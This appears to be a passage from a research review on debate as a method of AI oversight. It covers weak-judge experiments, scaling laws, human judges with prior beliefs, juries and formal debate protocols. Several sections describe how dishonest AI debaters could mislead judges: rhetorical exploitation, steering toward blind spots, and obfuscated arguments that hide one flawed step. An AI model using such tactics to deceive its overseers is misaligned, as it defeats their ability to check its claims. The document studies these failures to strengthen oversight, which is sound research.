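To test the first condition, they compared the critic's macro-F1 with that of a judge who saw only the proposed answer. The critic was clearly better in the three pairings that gained from debate. For gpt-oss it was slightly worse than the judge, and for the smaller Qwen pairing the difference was only 0.7 points. All the debaters were better at checking answers than at producing them, even in the pairings that did not gain from debate. Whether debate helps therefore depends on whether the critic is better at checking answers than this particular judge, not on whether it can find mistakes that it would make itself.

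The second condition is that the judge verifies objections. Suppose a critic objects that a program crashes when its input list is empty. A judge that verifies this will trace what the program does with an empty list. A judge that treats the objection as testimony may write that the critic has concerns and the proposer disagrees, then side with whichever sounds more convincing.

Elasky and colleagues reviewed transcripts to see how often judges worked through the problem themselves. In the pairings that gained from debate, judges did this in 78% to 100% of the correct verdicts reviewed, depending on the pairing and format. The gpt-oss judge did it in 67% to 82% of them without a critic, but only 16% to 31% with one. The smaller Qwen judge also checked less with a critic. Adding a critic can therefore reduce how much checking a judge does itself, even if its scores do not change.

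The verification rates cover only correct verdicts, so they don't measure whether a judge also checks a critic that is wrong. In their later post, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) report that the larger Qwen judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. They suspect that the judge mostly accepted the critic's verdict without checking it, despite instructions to do so. Part of the drop may also be because problems that mislead a critic are likely to be harder for the judge too.

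A weaker judge that mostly follows the critic adds little protection of its own. A developer could get nearly the same result by accepting the critic's verdict directly, and a critic with a reason to mislead could exploit the judge's trust. In the pairings that improved, judges that saw a critic scored within three points of that critic.

This may also explain why rebuttals added nothing. The critic's opening statement already contained its verdict and reasons. In the three pairings that gained, judges reached the same verdict with and without the later speeches 94% to 99% of the time. Kenton and colleagues also found no significant difference between one round and three.

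These results do not refute the theoretical case for longer debates. The debate about the charity's accounts, for example, would fail if it stopped after one round. In these experiments, the debaters gave free-form speeches, and no rule made them narrow their disagreement to something the judge could check. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) study the limits of this format in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*.

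Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. Both of Elasky and colleagues' conditions held in three pairings and both failed in two, so these results don't show whether either condition would be enough alone. The pairings that gained were also the most capable overall, and general capability might explain the difference. The critic and the judge also always came from the same family of models, so they may have missed the same errors, or the judge may have found a related model's reasoning easier to follow.

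### When the system's own defence does harm

In June 2026, Elasky and colleagues added three sets of difficult mathematics problems. Debate improved on consultancy in two of the three new pairings, bringing the total to five out of eight. The table shows the judge's macro-F1 on the mathematics problems in four conditions.

| Debater and judge | Answer alone | Consultancy | Answer and one critique | Full debate |
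|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

All three judges did worse after hearing the proposer defend its answer (consultancy) than after seeing the answer alone. Elasky and colleagues report, from reading transcripts, that these defences often led less capable judges to agree with wrong answers. Consultancy is therefore a poor baseline here. The gpt-oss judge scored 6.4 points higher with debate than with consultancy, but no higher than when it saw the answer alone, so the critic only offset the harm done by the proposer's defence.

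The larger Qwen pairing did better. Adding one critique raised its judge's score by 6.8 points over the answer alone, less than half of the 15.5-point gap between full debate and consultancy. When checking mathematical answers, leaving out the system's defence may be a simple first step, and a critic is worth adding only if it improves on judging the answer alone.

A commenter on the post questioned the use of macro-F1 because it gives higher scores to judges who accept and reject in more balanced proportions. Suppose half the answers are right and two judges guess at random. A judge who accepts half of the answers would have a macro-F1 of 0.50, but one who accepts 90% would get about 0.40. Since consultancy makes judges more likely to accept, macro-F1 could make debate look better than consultancy even if it didn't help judges tell right answers from wrong ones.

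Elasky and colleagues replied by calculating how random judges would score with the same acceptance rates as the larger Qwen judge on code. Random judges would score 0.498 for debate and 0.487 for consultancy, a gap of about one point, while the measured gap was 14 points. The choice of measure therefore doesn't explain the gain, but it affects how large the gain appears. In plain accuracy, debate beat consultancy by 7.6 points for that pairing on code, by about 11 points for each of the two pairings on the logic puzzles, and by 2.5 points for the larger Qwen pairing on mathematics.

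The commenter also objected that a critic who is free to agree is more like the judge's assistant than a debate opponent. Elasky and colleagues accepted that their format isn't adversarial. It resembles how a company might check ordinary answers, using a second model with no stake in the outcome. It is a weaker test of what happens when one system tries to deceive the judge, which was the main concern behind the original proposal. It also leaves open how critics and proposers would behave after training on the judge's verdicts.

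### As the gap widens

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how the chance of a correct verdict changes with the size of the capability gap. They used Elo ratings, a system from chess that converts a difference in points into a probability of winning. In their debate game, the judge wins by choosing the right answer, and the probability of this is

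p = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((D − J) ÷ 400))

where J is the model's rating as a judge and D is the rating of the debaters. If the two are equal, the judge is right half the time. If the judge's rating is 100 points higher, it is right 64% of the time.

Engels and colleagues rated each model separately as a judge and as a debater, and compared these ratings with its general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' replies. On three of the four question sets, more capable models were better judges but no better at making judges choose wrongly. The researchers had expected this, because the debaters argue against each other. On the fourth set, capability made little difference to either rating.

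Engels and colleagues then considered a chain in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees an even stronger one, and so on. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities of success multiply. Adding steps reduces the difference in strength at each step but creates more chances to fail, so they chose the number of steps that gave the highest overall chance of success.

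When two models are 400 points apart in general rating, the Elo formula implies that people would prefer the weaker model's reply about one time in eleven. At this gap, the estimated probability that oversight by debate succeeds is 51.7%, barely better than a coin toss between the two answers. If that figure came from a single step, the judge's rating would be about 12 points above the debaters'. If it came from two equally reliable steps, each would succeed about 72% of the time.

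At larger gaps, the curve flattens near 50%, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. This 50% floor also makes debate look better than the other three games Engels and colleagues tested, where estimated success at the same gap was between 9.4% and 13.5%. In one of those games, finding sabotage hidden in computer code, a random guess almost never wins.

The estimate assumes that the straight lines fitted to the measured ratings continue without levelling off. It also relies on Chatbot Arena votes, which are an imperfect measure of capability, and on models that were prompted to deceive rather than trained to do so. The debaters might also collaborate against the judge, which this version of the game does not allow for. The result is still a useful warning that a judge may learn almost nothing from a debate when the gap is large enough. Elasky and colleagues found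 that judges with little ability to solve a puzzle can still benefit if they can check a specific objection to the solution, so the size of the gap is not the only thing that matters.

### Critiques without a debate

If most of the benefit of debate comes from the critic's first statement, a written critique may be enough. Researchers at OpenAI tried this before any of the successful debates between language models. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to point out flaws in summaries, and people who saw these critiques found flaws they would otherwise have missed. Larger models wrote better critiques, but their own answers were also harder to criticise. A stronger model can therefore be a better critic and still struggle to criticise the answers of an equally strong model.

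*LLM critics help catch LLM bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to computer code. The AI critics caught more bugs than the people hired to review the code, but they also invented bugs, and an invented bug can mislead a reviewer who would have been right without help. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer invented ones, so the human reviewer was useful for filtering the critic's objections as well as for finding bugs.

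Invented flaws matter most when nearly all statements are sound, because baseless objections can then outnumber real ones. In principle, debate protects against this by letting the proposer answer objections. Most errors by the critics in Elasky and colleagues' study were failures to object to wrong answers, so the proposer seldom had a baseless objection to rebut. This may be another reason why rebuttals made no difference. They might help more with a critic that invents flaws more often.

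The judge can invent flaws too. In some debates about code, the Qwen judge accepted a solution after the critic's first statement but rejected it after the full debate, even though the proposer and the critic agreed that it was correct. Often the judge had made up a counterexample and made an arithmetic mistake in working through it. Telling the judge to check everything independently helps only if it can do the checks correctly.

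These experiments test whether an answer is right or a piece of work has flaws. They do not directly test whether a true but selective reply would mislead someone. A critic could point out what the reply left out if it knew the missing fact, just as an opponent can quote a passage hidden from the judge. The judge would then have to decide whether the omission matters, which is harder than checking whether a program fails.

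The table groups the results by the judge's main disadvantage in each test.

| Study | Gap | Judge | Task | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, 2022 | Information | People | Long passages | None over no arguments |
| Michael and colleagues, 2023 | Information | People | Hidden passages | 84% correct, against 74% with consultancy |
| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | Information | Models and people | Hidden passages | Models 76%, against 48% without help; people 88%, against 60% |
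| Kenton and colleagues, 2024 | Information | Four models | Hidden articles | Better than no help for three of four judges |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2024 | Capability | Four models | Mathematics, logic, science, images | Better than assigned consultancy; little or nothing over no help |
| Engels and colleagues, 2025 | Capability | Many models | Question answering | Estimated 51.7% success at a 400-point gap; guessing gives 50% |
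| Elasky and colleagues, May 2026 | Capability | Five weaker models | Code and logic | About 7 to 16 macro-F1 points over consultancy in three pairings; none in two |
| Elasky and colleagues, June 2026 | Capability | Three weaker models | Mathematics | Better than consultancy in two pairings; better than the answer alone in one |
| Saunders and colleagues, 2022 | Capability | People with written critiques | Summaries | More flaws found |
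| McAleese and colleagues, 2024 | Capability | People with written critiques | Code | More bugs found, with some invented |

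## How judges are misled by their beliefs and by rhetoric

Most judges in these experiments had no opinion about the question before the debate. People who check AI statements about vaccines or masks often do have one, and that opinion may affect which argument they find convincing.

### Judges with views on COVID-19

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) recruited 68 people in the United States to judge claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views, and half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. In the debates, two copies of GPT-4o argued over each claim and cited sources that the judge could not read. In the consultancies, a single copy defended an assigned answer, which was right about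 half the time. The table shows how often the judges were right before and after each debate or consultancy.

| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Mainstream judges were 15 points more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy. For sceptics the gap was under five points and not statistically significant.

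The two groups were about equally accurate at the start. People's general views on masks are apparently a poor guide to whether they know how cloth compares with surgical material. The experiment is therefore a weaker test of whether debate can overcome strong beliefs than its subject suggests.

Consultants were persuasive even when they were wrong. Judges switched 75% of the time when their first answer was wrong and the consultant argued for the right one, and 51% of the time when their first answer was right and the consultant argued against it. Debate did not correct significantly more wrong answers than consultancy, but judges abandoned far fewer right ones. Mainstream judges abandoned a right answer in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies.

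Debate also gave judges a better sense of how much they knew. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a judge's confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. The score improved from 0.272 to 0.231 with debate. With consultancy it worsened from 0.266 to 0.335, further above the 0.25 that a judge would get by always claiming 50% confidence.

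Some of the advantage may come from the judges rather than from debate. All 68 people took part in consultancies first, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. So the debate judges were more careful on average and had already practised.

Rahman and colleagues also tested climate claims, but only with AI judges. These judges' accuracy rose when a consultant argued for the truth and fell sharply when one argued for a falsehood. It varied less after debates. On the COVID-19 claims, GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time after a debate, about as often as people. Its accuracy rose to 78.5% when the researchers gave it a description of a human participant's background and beliefs to adopt and let the debaters see that description.

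### A group that started below chance

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports 507 human judgments on less heated subjects, such as supersonic aircraft and quantum computers. Participants first chose between two general statements, for example that humans have or have not developed supersonic aircraft. They then chose between two specific statements, for example that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it only funded exploratory research into them. In the main debate condition, they read three short speeches from each of two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again.

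Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, a statistically significant gain, and barely changed with consultancy. The counts in the table were calculated from the published percentages.

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92 | 80 |
| Right before | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Right after | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Wrong answers corrected | 19 of 54 | 16 of 39 |
| Right answers abandoned | 4 of 38 | 18 of 41 |

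The debate group initially scored below chance, and the consultancy group started ten points higher. The researchers had balanced the groups so that roughly half of the people held the true general belief, but they had not controlled for accuracy on the specific statements.

The debate group's low starting score left it more wrong answers to correct, which makes the gain from debate look larger. Based on the counts, if the group had started at 51.3% and changed its answers at the same rates, it would have finished at roughly 63%, a gain of 12 points instead of 16. The low start therefore accounts for only part of the improvement. Comparing only the final scores is less informative, because groups of this size could easily differ by nine points by chance.

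As in the COVID-19 experiment, debate and consultancy differed most in how many right answers people kept. Consultancy corrected a slightly larger share of wrong answers than debate did, but people abandoned 44% of their right answers after a consultancy and 11% after a debate. Consultancy also raised average confidence by 16 points without improving overall accuracy.

Debate only partly overcame false beliefs, raising accuracy from 20% to 44% among people who began with the wrong general belief. When the researchers asked a different group about a related statement that the debate had not covered, 58% answered correctly, which is not significantly better than guessing, so it is uncertain whether a correction carries over to other claims on the same topic. The researchers wrote the statements themselves from published sources and did not have experts verify them.

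Debate improved AI judges' accuracy much less consistently. The researchers tested them with no assigned belief and with instructions to hold either the true or the false general belief. The table shows accuracy before and after a debate, with statistically significant changes in bold.

| Judge | No assigned belief | Assigned beliefs, half of them false |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 52.3% → 50.8% |
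| GPT-5.2 | **84.8% → 90.4%** | 51.5% → 52.5% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.8% | **53.8% → 60.9%** |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | **50.3% → 60.1%** |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 52.5% → 53.8% |

Without an assigned belief, these models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so a debate had little room to improve their accuracy. Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, so a judge can also be too weak to benefit from a debate.

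The results with assigned beliefs are harder to interpret. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 16.7% to 5.6% when it was told to hold the false belief. But each model was instructed both to answer authentically from its assigned perspective and to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that sticks to a false belief under those instructions may just be playing its part, unlike a person who really believes that supersonic aircraft never existed.

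### Trusting the system under scrutiny

The most important belief may be that the AI is usually right. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave each of 106 freelancers 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants estimated how likely each of two possible answers was to be correct, read GPT-4's answer, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI. They knew that the model was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time". Half of the participants also received questions GPT-4 had written to guide their research.

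GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. The participants were right 73% of the time with the guidance and 74% without it. Each participant had spent around 16 hours on research, but on average they did no better than someone who accepted all of GPT-4's answers without reading them.

When GPT-4 was wrong, participants became more confident in its answer after reading it, and more confident again after doing their own research. Their confidence rose less than it did when the model was right, so the research had some value. But many participants counted finding no contradiction as support for the answer. One participant, whose research had not resolved a legal question, wrote: "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

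Finding no contradiction is good evidence for an answer only if the search would probably have exposed a mistake. Suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and a search would expose 80% of wrong answers but never cast doubt on a right one. A search that finds nothing should raise confidence to 94%. If the search would expose only 20% of wrong answers, confidence should rise to just 79%. The second case is probably more realistic for a layperson researching surgery for 20 minutes. The guidance did little to improve the search, since experts thought that only 39% of the model's questions were likely to lead a non-expert to the right answer.

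Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an influential 2022 experiment by Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, and suggest that many participants answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the language model. In the experiment, people who could talk to the model outperformed both the model and unaided people, which had looked like evidence that people could evaluate a model's answers by questioning it. On the factual questions, however, people did best when they did not talk to the model. Longer conversations also went with more wrong answers, though this may be partly because harder questions led to longer conversations.

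That strategy can work well without any skill at spotting errors. If someone knows 40% of the answers and defers to a model that is right 75% of the time on the rest, they will be right 85% of the time. The advantage disappears once the model knows everything the person knows, because the person then adds nothing and still accepts every mistake the model makes.

This is why Recchia and colleagues want researchers to compare debate with open consultancy, where the model chooses its own answer. They knew of no published method that had beaten this baseline with human judges and a leading model. The human experiments on COVID-19 and on supersonic aircraft used assigned consultancy, which is easier to beat. In an earlier experiment by Recchia and colleagues, GPT-3.5 alone was right 75% of the time. People who could chat with it were right 69% of the time, and those who also read one argument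 for each answer were right 73%.

### Four ways to sway a verdict

A debater can also win with arguments that persuade people whether or not the arguments are correct. Winning by taking advantage of a judge's predictable errors is called judge exploitation, or judge hacking in some papers.

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan et al., 2026) measured the effect of style by having language models debate four detective stories with known solutions. One side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Both were told to use only facts from the story. Each of 369 people read one debate, without the story, and chose who was guilty. In most debates, one side used one of four rhetorical devices, and the researchers assigned each device to the right side as often as to the wrong one.

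| Device | What the side using it did | Shift towards that side |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Placed facts so that an early impression would frame later ones | 9.2 points |
| Fallacies | Used faulty reasoning, such as a false choice between two options | 7.1 points |
| Jargon | Used technical or legal-sounding language | 7.2 points |
| Length | Spoke for longer and gave an extra supporting reason | 11.1 points |

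Across all four devices, judges moved 8.6 percentage points towards the side using the device (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). If judges would otherwise split evenly, that side would win about 59% of the verdicts. No single device had a statistically significant effect, and the data do not show which works best. The effect of length is also hard to interpret, because the longer argument contained an extra reason, and judges who preferred it may have been responding to that reason.

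Liu and colleagues' statistical model assumes that a rhetorical device adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of a verdict, which would mean that rhetoric influences undecided judges most. A judge with a 90% chance of choosing one side would shift by only about three percentage points. The judges in this experiment were close to guessing, so the same devices might have less effect when the evidence is clearer.

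The researchers also selected the debates behind this estimate for their effect on AI judges. Six AI models first judged each altered debate, and the researchers kept it only if at least one model switched to the side using the device and none switched away. Otherwise, they generated a new version. The result is therefore closer to what a debater could achieve by trying several versions of a speech on AI judges and keeping one that works. It doesn't show how much ordinary jargon or wordiness sways people.

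Few judges noticed the rhetorical devices. When asked after their verdicts, 30% correctly said which side had used one, and 11% correctly named the device. Judges who identified the side had chosen it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. Warning judges about rhetoric might help, but this comparison is weak evidence for that, because people who have just rejected an argument may be more willing to call it biased.

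Liu and colleagues also report that judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But each story used only one order, with that side speaking first in two stories and second in the other two, so the difference could arise because the first two stories were easier to judge. Holding each debate in both orders would separate the effect of order from that of the story. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, found the opposite bias in an AI judge, which favoured the second speaker when that speaker could reply to the first within the same round.

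Judges' accuracy may also depend on what they pay attention to. Of the people who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% of those who focused on things like motive or opportunity. This could mean that asking judges to check the physical evidence would help, or only that more careful readers tend to mention it.

### Persuasion and deception

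A system can be persuasive without deceiving anyone. In Liu and colleagues' debates, the devices also helped the side telling the truth. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate. To tell whether persuasive skill is a problem, a tester has to compare how often a system changes people's minds when it is right with how often it does so when it is wrong. The COVID-19 consultants were more persuasive when they argued for the truth, but a judge who accepted their arguments would still often have been misled.

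Judges can't reliably tell from the style of an argument whether a consultant is right. Rahman and colleagues had two AI models classify the persuasive strategies in their transcripts. The most common strategy was presenting conflicting evidence, whether the consultant was right or wrong. Appeals to critical thinking were somewhat more common among consultants who were wrong, and emotional appeals were rare in both groups.

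Carro and colleagues tested whether an AI debater's own beliefs affect how well it argues. They used moral dilemmas and contested questions, and counted a model's stance as a belief if it stayed the same when the question was repeated and reworded. Models persuaded the AI judge more often when they defended positions they held. But when another model compared the arguments side by side, it rated those that went against the debater's beliefs as better, especially in clarity and relevance, so a polished argument doesn't show that the system believes it.

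A debater's belief in an answer doesn't guarantee that the answer is true. Carro and colleagues point out that a debater sincerely convinced of a wrong answer could argue for it as effectively as an opponent arguing for the right one.

### Would experts judge better?

An obvious response is to use judges who know the subject. A surgeon may immediately recognise a false claim about a complication, while a layperson has to go by which side sounds more plausible. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that the confirmation bias they found may be weaker with expert judges.

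The evidence on how much expertise helps is thin and indirect. In Huang and colleagues' study, specialists missed many of the errors planted in reports from their own fields. In Recchia and colleagues' study, participants with medical, legal or constructed-language experience did not do significantly better than those without it. But the analysis measured the effect of each kind of experience across all the questions, so it could easily have missed a benefit of medical experience on questions about surgery alone.

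Experience of judging doesn't remove bias. Liu and colleagues cite *Blinking on the Bench*, in which Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich documented how courtroom judges rely on intuition and proposed countering it with checklists and a structured review of several factors. Liu and colleagues suggest a similar process for debates, in which a judge would assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to objections before choosing a side.

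None of these studies gave the same AI answers to specialists and laypeople, which would directly measure the value of expertise. Such a test would again have to score judges separately on the AI's right and wrong answers. Otherwise, an expert who defers to the AI on unfamiliar questions could be mistaken for a good judge of its reasoning.

### Juries and shared errors

Several judges may do better than one if they make different mistakes. The table shows how often the majority of a jury would be right under three assumptions.

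| Assumption | 1 juror | 3 jurors | 7 jurors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each juror is right 60% of the time, with independent errors | 60% | 65% | 71% |
| Each juror is right 60% of the time, but all make the same errors | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| A common misconception leaves each juror right 40% of the time, with otherwise independent errors | 40% | 35% | 29% |

Voudouris (2026), in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, warns that debaters can steer an argument towards a judge's blind spots. He proposes juries as a partial remedy for judges' systematic errors, but notes that when jurors share a misconception, adding more of them makes the verdict worse while making it look better supported. A skilled debater facing a jury would look for points on which most people are wrong in the same way.

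In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate*, the researchers also formed 72 juries, each made up of three people who had read the same debate, and counted their votes afterwards. The majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident jurors raised the after-debate figure to 65.3%. Confidence was a useful signal here, since people who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74% of the time.

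Most of this improvement came from the debate rather than from voting. Individual judges in the debate and deliberation experiments were right 61.3% of the time after reading a debate. A majority of three independent jurors with that accuracy would be right about 67% of the time, but the simple vote was right 62.5% of the time. Shared errors could explain the gap, but with only 72 groups, so could chance. Groups in which most members began with the false general belief were right 41.7% of the time after the debate, compared with 83.3% for the other groups.

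Discussing a debate did not measurably improve judges' accuracy. In another experiment, small groups talked for three to ten minutes after reading a debate. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 65.8 to 71.1 out of 100. People who instead discussed the debate with two AI models, each defending one of the answers, improved from 54.3% to 57.1%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

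Juries of AI models did worse when all the jurors were the same model. The researchers gave some copies of Claude Sonnet 4 the true general belief and the others the false one, so that one belief or the other had a majority of one. Voting in panels of three did not significantly improve accuracy, and seven jurors were not significantly better than three. Requiring a panel of three to agree reduced its accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Jurors in the minority were much more likely than those in the majority to change their answers during discussion, so panels tended to settle on the majority's view whether or not it was right.

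When seven jurors came from several models, discussion raised their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, while it lowered the accuracy of panels of seven Claude copies from 50.9% to 48.1%. The researchers also had jurors in the mixed panels imitate people from different demographic backgrounds, so the improvement can't be attributed to the variety of models alone.

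## Limits that no judge can argue away

Researchers could measure the errors of these judges and juries only because they knew the right answers. Evans and colleagues consider a harder case, in which an AI system understands a subject better than everyone who might evaluate it and makes a claim they can't verify. If the evaluators penalise the claim, users lose the benefit of the system's better understanding. If they assume it is correct, the system can lie freely about anything they can't check.

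In 2021, Evans and colleagues saw this mostly as a future problem, because a group of human experts with enough time and money could still outperform AI on almost every question. The problem is closer now. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) write that AI systems match, and sometimes outperform, human experts on a range of difficult tasks.

Evaluators could also let the system make the claim as long as it expresses enough doubt. Evans and colleagues would allow this, so that AI systems can challenge a mistaken consensus. But users then can't rely on the claim, and a skilled deceiver may persuade some of them anyway. A system trained to be truthful about questions people can check might also be truthful about questions they can't, but Evans and colleagues consider this very unclear.

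Debate is one proposed way to go beyond human evaluation. It is attractive because neither debater has to be trustworthy. Its supporters have tried to prove that the honest debater wins under suitable rules.

### What the proofs promise

Complexity theory studies how the time, memory and other resources needed to solve a problem increase as the problem grows. Irving and colleagues used it in 2018 to work out which problems a judge can settle with the help of debaters. An adviser who hands over a proof can help only if the proof is short enough for the judge to check. With two ideal debaters, the judge can settle any problem in a class called PSPACE, which contains the problems a computer can solve with memory that grows only moderately (polynomially) with the size of the problem, even if the computation takes longer than anyone could wait.

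One example is whether the first player can force a win from some position in a board game whose rules limit how long a game can last. There may be far too many possible games to examine, but two debaters who disagree about the answer can settle it by playing a single game. The judge only has to know the rules and see who won.

This works only if both debaters play optimally, meaning that each always finds its best argument, however much computing that takes. If one of them makes mistakes, the other may win despite being wrong about the position. UK AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, notes that if optimal debaters could also cross-examine each other, they could help the judge go further and settle any problem in NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions take exponentially long to check. But it calls the assumption of unlimited computing power unrealistic.

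To apply these results to human judgement, theorists often treat the judge as an oracle, a black box that answers questions. They imagine a long procedure that would settle the original question by consulting the oracle many times, for example by asking a person about every step of an argument. The full procedure would take too long, so debate serves as a shortcut. The proofs show that debate leads to the same result as the full procedure, but not that this result is true. If the person would have been wrong about an important step, even a perfect debate can end with the same mistake.

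### How little the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, February 2026) calculates how many bits (single zeros or ones) of a debate the judge must inspect to reach the right verdict. For any problem in PSPACE, this number grows only in proportion to log n, where n is the number of bits in the problem. Doubling the length of the problem therefore adds only a fixed number of bits for the judge to inspect. The full result covers a slightly larger class, PSPACE/poly, which also allows some advice prepared in advance for each problem size.

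The method is a form of cross-examination. Suppose a calculation consists of a million logic gates, each of which combines two bits into one. One debater, Alice, writes down the output of every gate. The other, Bob, names a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. Naming one gate in a million takes 20 bits. The judge reads those, and then reads three more: the output that Alice wrote for this gate and its two inputs. If the gate should output 1 only when both inputs are 1, and Alice wrote 1 for the inputs 1 and 0, she loses. In general,

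bits inspected ≤ log₂(number of gates) + 3

This gives 23 bits for a million gates and 43 for a trillion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a problem of a million bits, which needs only about 20 queries. That is roughly the minimum for any problem whose answer depends on all of its bits. For harder problems, the proof guarantees only some multiple of that number.

By inspecting 23 bits, the judge has checked one gate against a table of rules, but doesn't know whether the other 999,999 are right or what the calculation is for. The verdict is reliable only because Bob has examined every gate and would have named a faulty one. If he overlooks the fault and names a sound gate, the judge sees a correct step and accepts a false answer. Alice and Bob still have to write and check a million values, so the method saves time only for the judge.

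Arguments in words don't consist of gates either. To decide whether a study supports a claim, a person usually needs to know what the claim means and how the researchers did the study, which takes far more than three bits of information. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how many queries the judge would need if the debaters had limited computing power, or if the judge were a language model whose workings the debaters couldn't exploit.

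### One flaw in 100 steps

Bob could find the faulty gate because every gate was easy to check. Suppose instead that a dishonest system defends a false conclusion with an argument of 100 difficult steps, all of which must hold. Only one step is flawed. The honest opponent has good evidence that the conclusion is false, but nobody, including the dishonest system, can tell which step is flawed. The judge can have only one step investigated thoroughly.

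If one step in a 100-step argument is flawed and the opponent can't tell which, it has a 1% chance of disputing the right one. Otherwise, the disputed step holds up and the dishonest system wins. If each step rests on another 100 steps, and the flaw is in one of those, the opponent's chance falls to one in 10,000. Theorists call this an obfuscated argument.

The opponent could object that long arguments are fragile. If each of 100 steps had an independent 99% chance of being sound, all of them would be sound only 37% of the time. But the same objection applies to an honest argument with 100 equally plausible steps. The judge therefore faces the evaluators' dilemma again, and will either accept the objection and reject sound arguments or ignore it and accept flawed ones.

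Barnes described an example in 2020 that uses a very large number, the product of two primes. A fast test can show that the number isn't prime without finding its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime, divides all the smaller numbers into ranges, and says that none contains a factor. The opponent knows that this is false for at least one range, but can't say which without finding a factor. There is no known fast way to do that, and a widely used form of encryption depends on the difficulty. Whichever range the opponent picks, the dishonest debater divides it again, and the opponent has to guess again.

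In this example, the opponent could ask the judge to run the fast test instead. The problem is more serious when the judge can't follow the opponent's reasons for doubt. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) reports that such obfuscated arguments arose naturally in Barnes's earlier trials of debate.

### Writing out the whole argument

One solution is to require a debater to write out the complete argument, down to steps that a person could judge, so that the flaw can't stay hidden. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras introduced this method, called doubly-efficient debate, in 2023. They proved that an honest debater with limited computing power can always win under these rules. Li and colleagues note that the judge may need to consult a human only once.

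The proof assumes that a complete argument exists and is short enough to write out. For a large computer program, the debater would have to explain how and why every part works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance. If a claim rests on 100 steps, each of those on another 100, and each of those on 100 more, the full argument has a million steps at the bottom level. An ordinary debate would follow a single path from the claim down to one of those steps.

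Some of what a capable system knows may not fit this format. UK AISI warns that a system might have difficulty turning knowledge it acquired through rules of thumb into step-by-step arguments. A doctor, for example, may recognise an illness at a glance without being able to write out a complete proof of the diagnosis. Evaluators who accepted only fully written arguments could not use such knowledge.

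### Betting on where the flaw is

Prover–estimator debate, first published in 2025 and revised in July 2026, keeps the shortcut but changes who has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, defends an answer. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely her claims are to be true. The debate has six steps:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice divides the question into a few smaller claims and says whether Bob's estimate was too high, too low or about right.
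3. Bob estimates how likely the smaller claims are, separately and in combination.
4. If his new estimates imply a different answer to the larger question, Alice gains points when she predicted the direction of the change and loses points when she predicted the opposite.
5. Alice picks a smaller claim that she thinks Bob has misjudged, and they repeat the process from step 2.
6. At the last level, human judgement replaces Bob's estimates, and Alice gains or loses according to how far off he was.

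Alice's gains are Bob's losses, and the points at stake grow from round to round.

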